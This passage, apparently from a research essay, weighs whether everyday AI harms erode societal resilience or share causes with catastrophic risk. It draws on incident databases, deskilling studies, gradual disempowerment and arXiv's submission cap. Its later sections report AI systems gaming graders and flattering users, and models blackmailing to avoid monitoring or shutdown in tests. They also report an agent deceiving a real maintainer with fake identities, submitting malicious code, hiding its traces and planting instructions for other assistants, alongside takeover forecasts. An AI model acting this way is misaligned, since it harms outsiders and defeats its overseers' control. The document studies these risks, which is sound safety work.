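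Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulating harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is easier to defend because it does not need the sixth step. It would still be a strong reason to care about accumulating harms, since hundreds of millions of people could die in a collapse from which humanity later recovered.

### Missing thresholds

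Another objection is that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to yield predictions. Kasirzadeh answers that its complexity is an advantage because the world is complicated. She adds that researchers could monitor how AI's effects combine, look for early warning signs, and test the hypothesis with computer simulations.

But a realistic account can still be useless for prediction. To give a warning, researchers would need to know what to measure and at what level society would break. Kasirzadeh lists how to identify these critical thresholds among her open questions. Without a threshold, the hypothesis is very hard to refute, because if society survives the next ten years of AI harms, a supporter can say that the damage hasn't reached the breaking point yet.

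Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why the damage is hard to measure. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic and reasonable, but over months the assistant learns which explanations the user likes and keeps offering them. A reviewer who checked the answers one by one would find nothing wrong. If the user became isolated, it would also be hard to tell whether the assistant had contributed or the user had turned to it because they were already lonely.

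Li and colleagues conclude that low visibility is no reason to treat such harms as unimportant. That is fair, but low visibility is not evidence that the harms are severe either. Nor is repeated use, which Li and colleagues note can help people as well as harm them. Measuring AI's effects on institutions, which section 6 examines, would therefore do more to test the accumulative hypothesis than further scenarios would.

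### Whether societies would adapt

Kasirzadeh does not answer the objection that people would notice the damage and respond, as they often do after floods. Jedlička (2026) develops this objection at length in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that she and other writers on gradual AI risks include only feedback that makes things worse, not feedback that would slow the damage. He complains that people in their scenarios watch society slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

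Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to Hollywood writers, who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects the damage to differ between countries. The European Union has a stronger tradition of social security than the United States and may absorb job losses better, and China's government could restrict AI more tightly. These differences make a collapse everywhere at once less likely.

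His criticism of Kasirzadeh is a little too strong. Her diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and she recognises that corrective feedback can contain a problem until it reaches a critical threshold. But she assumes rather than shows that the overall trend is downward. Bales at least mentions that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation. He also accepts that a polycrisis might make people warier of a takeover, but doubts that this would make up for society's reduced capacity to act.

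In the resilience model, the outcome depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. In every row of the next table, harm is 3 points a month and repair starts at 2, but the rows differ in how repair changes as damage builds up.

| How repair responds | Monthly repair | Resilience after 12 months | Resilience after 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2 | 88 | 60 |
| Damage weakens it | 2 per cent of current resilience | 87 | 40 |
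| Damage prompts more of it | 2, plus 0.05 for each point lost | 91 | 83 |

The second row represents Bales's view, and resilience there would reach zero in under five years. The third row represents Jedlička's objection. Resilience there never falls below 80, because at that level repair has risen to match harm, so society could survive a shock of 70 at any time. After one year, the three cases are only 4 points apart. Real measurements would be much rougher, so researchers might not be able to tell the cases apart until much later.

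However, the machine-breaking Jedlička describes often had only a short-lived effect, and he expects resistance to AI to bring serious conflict. He suggests that the most consequential disruption could come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, before the technology itself does the damage. In the model, a violent response could count as harm as well as repair.

### Gradual disempowerment

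People could also lose control of their future through AI that works well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People can vote, strike or boycott, but they also have influence simply because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour's share of GDP in the United States has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

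If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, this dependence would fade. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies could spend their AI profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose so much influence that they couldn't get the resources they need to live.

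Unlike Kasirzadeh's path, this one needs neither a series of harms nor a trigger. The economy might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve while it was happening. Each AI system could be doing what its owner asked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

Counting AI harms could therefore miss people's loss of influence entirely. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a model that makes fewer mistakes and discriminates less. Everyday harms fall, but fewer people decide who gets a loan. If every bank, ministry and newspaper did the same, the harm figures would improve each year while people lost influence.

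Kulveit and colleagues propose different measurements, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. Their account also lacks a threshold, because they don't know at what point the loss of influence would become critical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the change until they had already given up authority, and calls for a formal definition of that change.

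Some researchers treat the two paths as one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a single category for gradual loss of control, which it defines in Kasirzadeh's terms and illustrates with Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. Combining the paths hides a practical difference, because a fall in everyday harms would be good news if Kasirzadeh is right, but it would be weak evidence of whether people were losing influence.

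*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but think they could come to matter less. They compare a state funded by AI to states funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, though it was a democracy long before it found oil. Today's democracies would also have established institutions before AI took over most of the work. But Norway's government still depends on people to staff its offices, courts and army, and a state run largely by AI would not.

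People could also depend on AI without being permanently disempowered. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment would require people to lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Passengers depend on pilots, but an airline can dismiss a pilot and governments can change the rules of aviation. The question is whether people could still remove AI systems or change the rules governing them once those systems ran most of the economy and the security forces.

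*Who's in Charge?* (2026) links this long-term process to how people use AI assistants now. It argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Those teams could displace people who work without AI if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Some ordinary uses of AI might then contribute to disempowerment without appearing in any record of harms.

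Reducing everyday harms could speed up this process, much as a levee can encourage building on a floodplain. A hospital that doesn't trust an AI system to diagnose patients will keep its doctors in charge. If the developer fixes the system's errors, fewer patients come to harm, and the hospital has more reason to let the system decide.

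## Whether present AI harms weaken society's defences

In the resilience model, society declines only if harm outpaces repair. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to measure how well people and institutions cope now and again some years later. A fall would mean that society's defences had eroded, and a rise would mean that society had learned, as with the preparation that helped to cut flood damage along the Danube between 2002 and 2013. Most of the available figures are counts of AI harms instead, and a society can suffer more harms while getting better at handling them.

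### Three collections of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive built from news stories, court documents and other published sources. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a meaningful part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A voice-cloning scam therefore counts if a bank employee stops the transfer, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't if nobody relied on it.

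The database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) grouped the 148 incidents added from May through July by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27), political influence operations (25), errors in legal filings and other formal records (19), and accidents with vehicles, robots and other machines (18). Only five incidents concerned jobs, prices or profiling.

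The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 19,500 entries at the beginning of December 2026. Language models sort news reports into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The OECD gives two figures for new entries, 10 a day and 30 a day. The higher one looks right, because the OECD page showed 17,048 entries in mid-September, which means the total grew by about 33 a day between then and December.

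Many of these entries are not harms. The hazards added on 1 December 2026 included a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit, and a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that property and gold could lose much of their value. One incident entry covered both a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network and real attacks on the Canadian government. Those attacks apparently also had their own entry.

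The third collection, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, uses language models to classify 1,600 incidents from the first, the AI Incident Database, by cause and severity. Each incident gets a separate severity score for each type of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The Initiative reports that incidents with moderate or severe harm of more than one type almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. Only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half.

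Severity is hard to rate, even for people. In a pilot for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. A modest trend in average severity could easily result from how incidents were rated rather than from a change in the incidents themselves.

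### Why the counts rise

Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Over the same period, far more people started using AI and far more journalists started writing about it. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

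The count also depends on what the editors look for. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton says that reports of fake election videos there led him to search older local coverage. A similar search in another small country might have found as many. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and reports in English, and to miss harms inside private organisations and harms that look like ordinary administration. Voluntary reporting distorts this record much as it distorts records of workplace injuries.

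Local disaster records have some of these problems too, but they are better suited to studying erosion. DesInventar records each loss by municipality, so researchers can look up how many people live there and check what happened in the next disaster. They can't do this for a fake investment advertisement on Facebook, which isn't tied to a municipality. The AI Incident Database also gives each event a single entry, whatever its size. For example, it has one entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one for a fake poster announcing the death of an Indian actor.

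Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form,

$$\text{reported harms} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share reported}.$$

They applied this to conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot for thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

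| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | almost halved |

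By these estimates, each conversation with a chatbot had become safer, although the total harm still grew. Someone who looked only at the databases would think that chatbots had become much more dangerous. Many of the OECD entries were duplicates or general stories about the problem. After Mengesha and colleagues removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The yearly totals also don't show a change within 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assume that about 60 per cent of the conversations went badly until July, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October, after OpenAI had released and then updated its GPT-5 model. Their figures for the number of users imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 a week in December 2025, although weekly use grew sevenfold in between.

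This is measured learning, though by a developer rather than the public. The estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's own tests of how its models handled difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues extend the results to every other company's chatbots, though chatbots that play characters, which are popular with teenagers, may be worse. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

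The method works less well for the harms that would matter most to a society's defences. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. New laws probably won't provide the missing data soon. The European Union requires companies to report serious incidents with certain systems, but it doesn't have to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious incidents.

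### Trust in genuine evidence

In a crisis, people have to recognise a real warning and act on it. The *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), argues that harmful information erodes trust and obstructs aid, and that AI produces and spreads it faster. About 60 organisations sent written contributions, and 40 volunteers from 10 countries did research in their communities. Their accounts establish that rumours can get in the way of relief work, but not that trust has fallen or how much of any fall is due to AI. The IFRC itself asks for stronger evidence. The report also has an example of learning, in which a community member in China describes rescuers who knew how to deal with rumours and so carried on while other teams retreated.

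The AI Incident Database lists a few cases in which AI interfered with an emergency response. In April 2026, an apparently AI-generated image misled authorities searching for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea. A robotaxi reportedly got in the way of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. These incidents obstructed the responses directly, but they don't necessarily make later searches or ambulance journeys go worse.

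In two other entries, chatbots rejected genuine evidence. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok reportedly misidentified a real photograph of a graveyard, taken after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a picture of an unrelated disaster. Grok also reportedly called a real video of the Israeli prime minister a deepfake while rumours were spreading that he was dead. Checking with a chatbot made things worse in these cases, even though it is a sensible response to deepfakes, but two cases can't show how often this happens.

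*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) is named after the advantage that liars gain when people know that evidence can be faked. It reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on how people react when politicians call real evidence fake. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, followed by invented statements in which the politicians dismissed the stories as misinformation. The denials increased support for the politicians when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly failed against video. They did not reduce general trust in the media.

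A single false denial can work, but the experiments found no wider erosion of trust. However, they predate the best of today's video generators, and people who have since seen many convincing fakes may trust video less. The experiments also tested reactions to only a few statements, so they don't show whether years of such statements would erode trust.

A fall in average trust would be hard to interpret in any case. Suppose a town receives 100 urgent messages in a year, 90 genuine and 10 fake. Someone who believes them all falls for 10 fakes, while someone who ignores them all misses 90 real warnings. Someone who has learned to check by calling back on a known number may trust unexpected messages less than before and still make fewer mistakes than either. Surveys that measure only how much people trust the news cannot distinguish this useful caution from cynicism that would be dangerous in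 a flood.

### Skill after the AI is gone

AI could also weaken a society by doing work that people then forget how to do. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

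Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had built up over years. They may instead have become less attentive, in which case their performance might recover soon after the AI was switched off for good, but the study did not follow them long enough to tell.

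*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI help with mathematics among nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those given an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A second group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of simply providing answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice than the students without AI and about as well as them in the exam.

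The students were still learning the material, so those who used the ordinary chatbot probably failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one. The result also suggests that much depends on how people use AI, since only one of the two designs did harm. Neither version made students better at working alone, despite their gains during practice.

How much lost skill matters depends on whether the AI will be there when people need it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI helps a hospital find five more cases of a disease per 100 patients, but that its doctors find six fewer whenever the system is down. If it is down for 1 per cent of patients, the average gain is

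$$0.99 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 6 = 4.89 \text{ cases per 100 patients.}$$

The hospital should clearly use the system. But if a cyberattack shut it down in every hospital at once, they would all lose those six cases, perhaps during an emergency. Like a levee, the system improves the average result but makes the worst one worse. Regular practice without AI could limit the loss, though this wasn't tested in the Polish study.

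Research on judgement is more mixed. Li and colleagues describe a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world company. They also describe a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect of the kind of conversation on any measured outcome. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but unhappy people may have been more likely to use it. Another study followed users of AI companions for one week and found that they felt less lonely just after using them.

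These studies concern loneliness and social life rather than decisions in an emergency. Someone might become more dependent on a chatbot for advice about friends and still follow an evacuation order. To show a link to resilience, researchers would need to test emergency decisions as well.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before or without formal peer review, relies on volunteers to screen what comes in. Writing a paper used to take long enough to limit how many one person could send. AI has weakened that limit. The archive therefore introduced a cap of two new papers a month per submitter on 1 October 2026, which Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

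| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month with the cap | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, then about two years to double again. In its artificial intelligence section, they grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to the Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026), while other sections roughly doubled. Some of the growth is useful research that AI helped people finish sooner. But arXiv complains of "thin" papers with little content, and of "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several submissions.

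Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions in October were 4 per cent above September's. Average growth over the previous two years was just under 3 per cent a month, so the cap had no obvious immediate effect on the total. But one month is weak evidence, because submissions vary with the academic calendar and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

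The cap may be too loose to change the total much. Suppose 35,000 people submit one paper each and 1,000 people submit five each, which makes 40,000 papers. If everyone obeyed the cap, the total would fall by 3,000, or 7.5 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if co-authors took turns submitting. The academic blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors.

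arXiv is under pressure, but it is unclear whether its defences are eroding or adapting. September's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five submissions. Boboris gives no earlier figure for tickets, so we can't tell whether each paper now causes more work. Erosion would mean that the archive had become worse at its job, for instance because screening took longer, more bad papers got through or volunteers gave up. The published numbers measure only the archive's workload, so they don't show whether this has happened.

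The archive noticed the problem and adapted its rules. It had already stopped accepting most review and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere, a change that The Decoder attributes to limited resources for checking quality. But these restrictions also burden honest authors. Even a rejected paper uses up one of the month's two places, so a careful scientist with three good results may have to wait. An institution that copes by rationing its service keeps going but does less for some of the people who depend on it.

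The most useful later figures would be screening times, the share of bad papers that get through and the number of active moderators. Steady figures as submissions grow would mean the archive has adapted successfully, while
worsening ones despite the cap would be evidence of erosion.

Errors in published papers give a rough idea of what gets past human checks. ChatAI reports that a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers found invented references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 at the beginning of 2026. The rate rose tenfold in about three years, although more than 99.6 per cent of the latest papers had no detected invented references. This is closer to evidence that defences are eroding than arXiv's workload is, because these papers were published. Even so, journals could be catching a larger share of invented references than before and still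 publishing more of them, if the number that authors submit has grown fast enough.

Courts face a similar problem. The AI Incident Database lists many cases in which judges or opposing lawyers found invented quotations or precedents in a filing, and several lawyers received sanctions. The courts' defences worked in those cases, though dealing with the inventions took some time. In one Indian case, the tribunal itself reportedly relied on precedents that an AI had made up. Nobody can calculate from these entries how often courts miss invented precedents, because undetected ones never reach the database.

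### Harm from repeated use

Slow harm from a chatbot is hard to see and to trace to a cause (section 5). Li and colleagues add that it is hard to measure, because researchers first have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and these choices can change the result.

Averages are a particular problem because opposite effects on different people can cancel out. Li and colleagues cite research on teenagers in which social media use went with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no clear change for the rest. If a chatbot made 50 people two points happier and another 50 two points unhappier, the average effect would be zero. The four-week trial's null result could conceal a pattern like this. Looking through subgroups afterwards is a poor remedy, because a researcher who checks 20 of them at the usual 5 per cent level should expect about one false finding even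 if the chatbot affects nobody.

Repeated use alone doesn't show harm, so Li and colleagues want researchers to say in advance which outcome would count as harmful, and to compare versions of a system that differ in one respect, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations. They also warn that monitoring people's use over months can itself do harm, since it may require access to very private conversations.

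### What a study would have to follow

None of this research shows that everyday AI harms have left a society less able to handle a crisis. The best evidence of erosion concerns individual skill, which declined because of a helpful tool rather than a harmful one. Reducing fraud or biased decisions would not help doctors keep their skills. The best evidence of learning, the improvement in how chatbots respond to suicidal users, also has little to do with how a society handles a crisis. Both kinds of evidence are compatible with resilience falling slowly, rising slowly or staying the same.

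A direct test would measure the same capacity before and after a period of AI harm, in places that suffered a lot of it and in similar places that did not. Suppose 80 per cent of residents in two groups of towns follow a genuine flood warning in a drill. Two years later, after a wave of voice-cloning scams, 68 per cent do so in the towns that the scammers targeted and 76 per cent in the others. The estimated erosion from the scams is

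$$(80 - 68) - (80 - 76) = 8 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The second bracket removes changes that affected everybody, such as a general loss of interest in drills. The drill should include some fake warnings, so that towns where people have only become more careful aren't mistaken for towns that have lost their defences. The equivalent for skills is a test with the AI switched off, repeated over several years and again after people have practised without it.

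Scammers don't choose their targets at random, so the towns might have differed from the start. Researchers can't ethically assign people to be defrauded, but a telephone company could give a new scam filter to a randomly chosen half of its customers a year before the rest. If those customers later responded better to real warnings than the others, preventing an everyday harm would have strengthened a defence that people need in a disaster. Even if they didn't, the filter would still have saved them money.

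## Everyday and catastrophic AI risks that share a cause

Everyday AI harms could be a sign of catastrophic risk even if they don't weaken society's defences, because the two may share a cause. Floods in Dhaka are a sign of its earthquake risk in the same way. The main candidates for a shared cause are training that rewards approval or high scores, insecure software, haste, and over-reliance on AI output. All four plausibly cause everyday harms. The evidence that they could also cause a catastrophe is weaker, and varies a good deal among them.

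### Training that rewards approval or high scores

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's replies validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model also supported users' delusions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

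OpenAI traced the flattery partly to how it had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a system scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

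OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not the result of an experiment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The explanation is still plausible, because flattery is an easy way to earn approval.

Reward hacking is a similar problem, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that quits before the tests run, because the grader counts this as a pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that such tricks can turn into a general tendency to pursue whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards.

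In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, a form of reward hacking, went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious people in other tests. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat, then checked how it behaved in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could gain a larger role at a firm by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

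Misbehaviour in these situations rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, Jose and Stastny found that the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated. The amount of cheating is therefore a poor guide to the wider risk, since two models could cheat on every task and only one of them resort to blackmail. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no benefit from such instructions, so the effect may depend on the model or the training.

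A model that pursues high scores is hard to tell from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training.

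The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose, during a programming task, between finishing the work and keeping a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

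| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted, and this wasn't simply because it had become easier to influence. In a separate set of programming tests, the grader's preferences influenced the models more as training went on, while the models' choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

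The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others. But the results reveal a problem with using everyday harms as a warning. If OpenAI corrected every mistake in its grading, a score-seeking model would stop causing these harms but would still seek high scores. It might then behave badly only where nobody was grading it, or where it could take control of the grading.

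Serious misbehaviour may have sources other than faulty rewards, so a developer could fix its grading and still have the problem. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from many companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that, for Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, the main reason was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, so the models had little training in behaving well while using tools. In unfamiliar situations they fell back on patterns from their original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. Misbehaviour also declined during reinforcement learning in these experiments, whereas faulty rewards would be expected to increase it.

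The best-known warning that connects score-seeking to catastrophe came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that one person could no more stop them than stop the US military (Wells (2026), *Driverless*, quotes the full definition). Part of his argument is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

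Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gives a 1 in 3 chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government if development doesn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If the two estimates rest on similar assumptions, they imply a roughly 30 per cent chance that such a system would take over. These are one expert's judgements, and the experiments can't confirm them. The experiments show that score-seeking can grow during training and that cheating can spread to other misbehaviour in tests, but a takeover would also require far greater abilities and the failure of many other defences.

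### Insecure software and capable agents

A thief who wants card numbers and a hostile state that wants to cut off electricity may both start with a stolen password or outdated software, and AI can help either of them break in. If an online shop and an electricity company use the same faulty program, fixing it can protect both. But an intruder in the electricity company's office network would usually still have to reach the equipment that controls the supply, so the shared weakness explains only part of the larger attack.

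Much everyday AI fraud works by tricking people rather than exploiting faulty software, so no software update will stop a father from sending money to a scammer who has cloned his daughter's voice. But tricking people can also be part of a serious cyberattack, as a test in Britain showed in July 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents the task of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

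In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions that other people's AI coding assistants might follow. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

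AISI had made the behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. But agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions, and AISI had never told them to deceive anyone.

The incident meets both conditions in section 4 for an informative near miss. An AI-run attack on a power grid would involve the same source of danger, an agent able to break into systems and deceive people. It would also require the same barrier to fail, the training that should stop a model from attacking strangers. AISI had no live monitoring designed to catch the agent if that training failed. A person's caution was the barrier that held, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow.

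The rate in this test is not a general one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records in which Claude models might have had internet access. The search found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one per 47,000 records, and Anthropic later found a fourth. The two rates cover different models, tests and kinds of action, and a search can miss incidents. But the gap between the rates is too large for anyone to use either to predict how often agents would attack strangers in ordinary use.

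AISI's researchers then replayed the attack in a simulation to try to find out why it had happened (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In the original run, the agent had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to its notes, some of them stating that he was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three runs out of 25.

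Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that he was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the bad reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion allows them to finish a task. They call their evidence for this indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the incident has the same cause as reward hacking.

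They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
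| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

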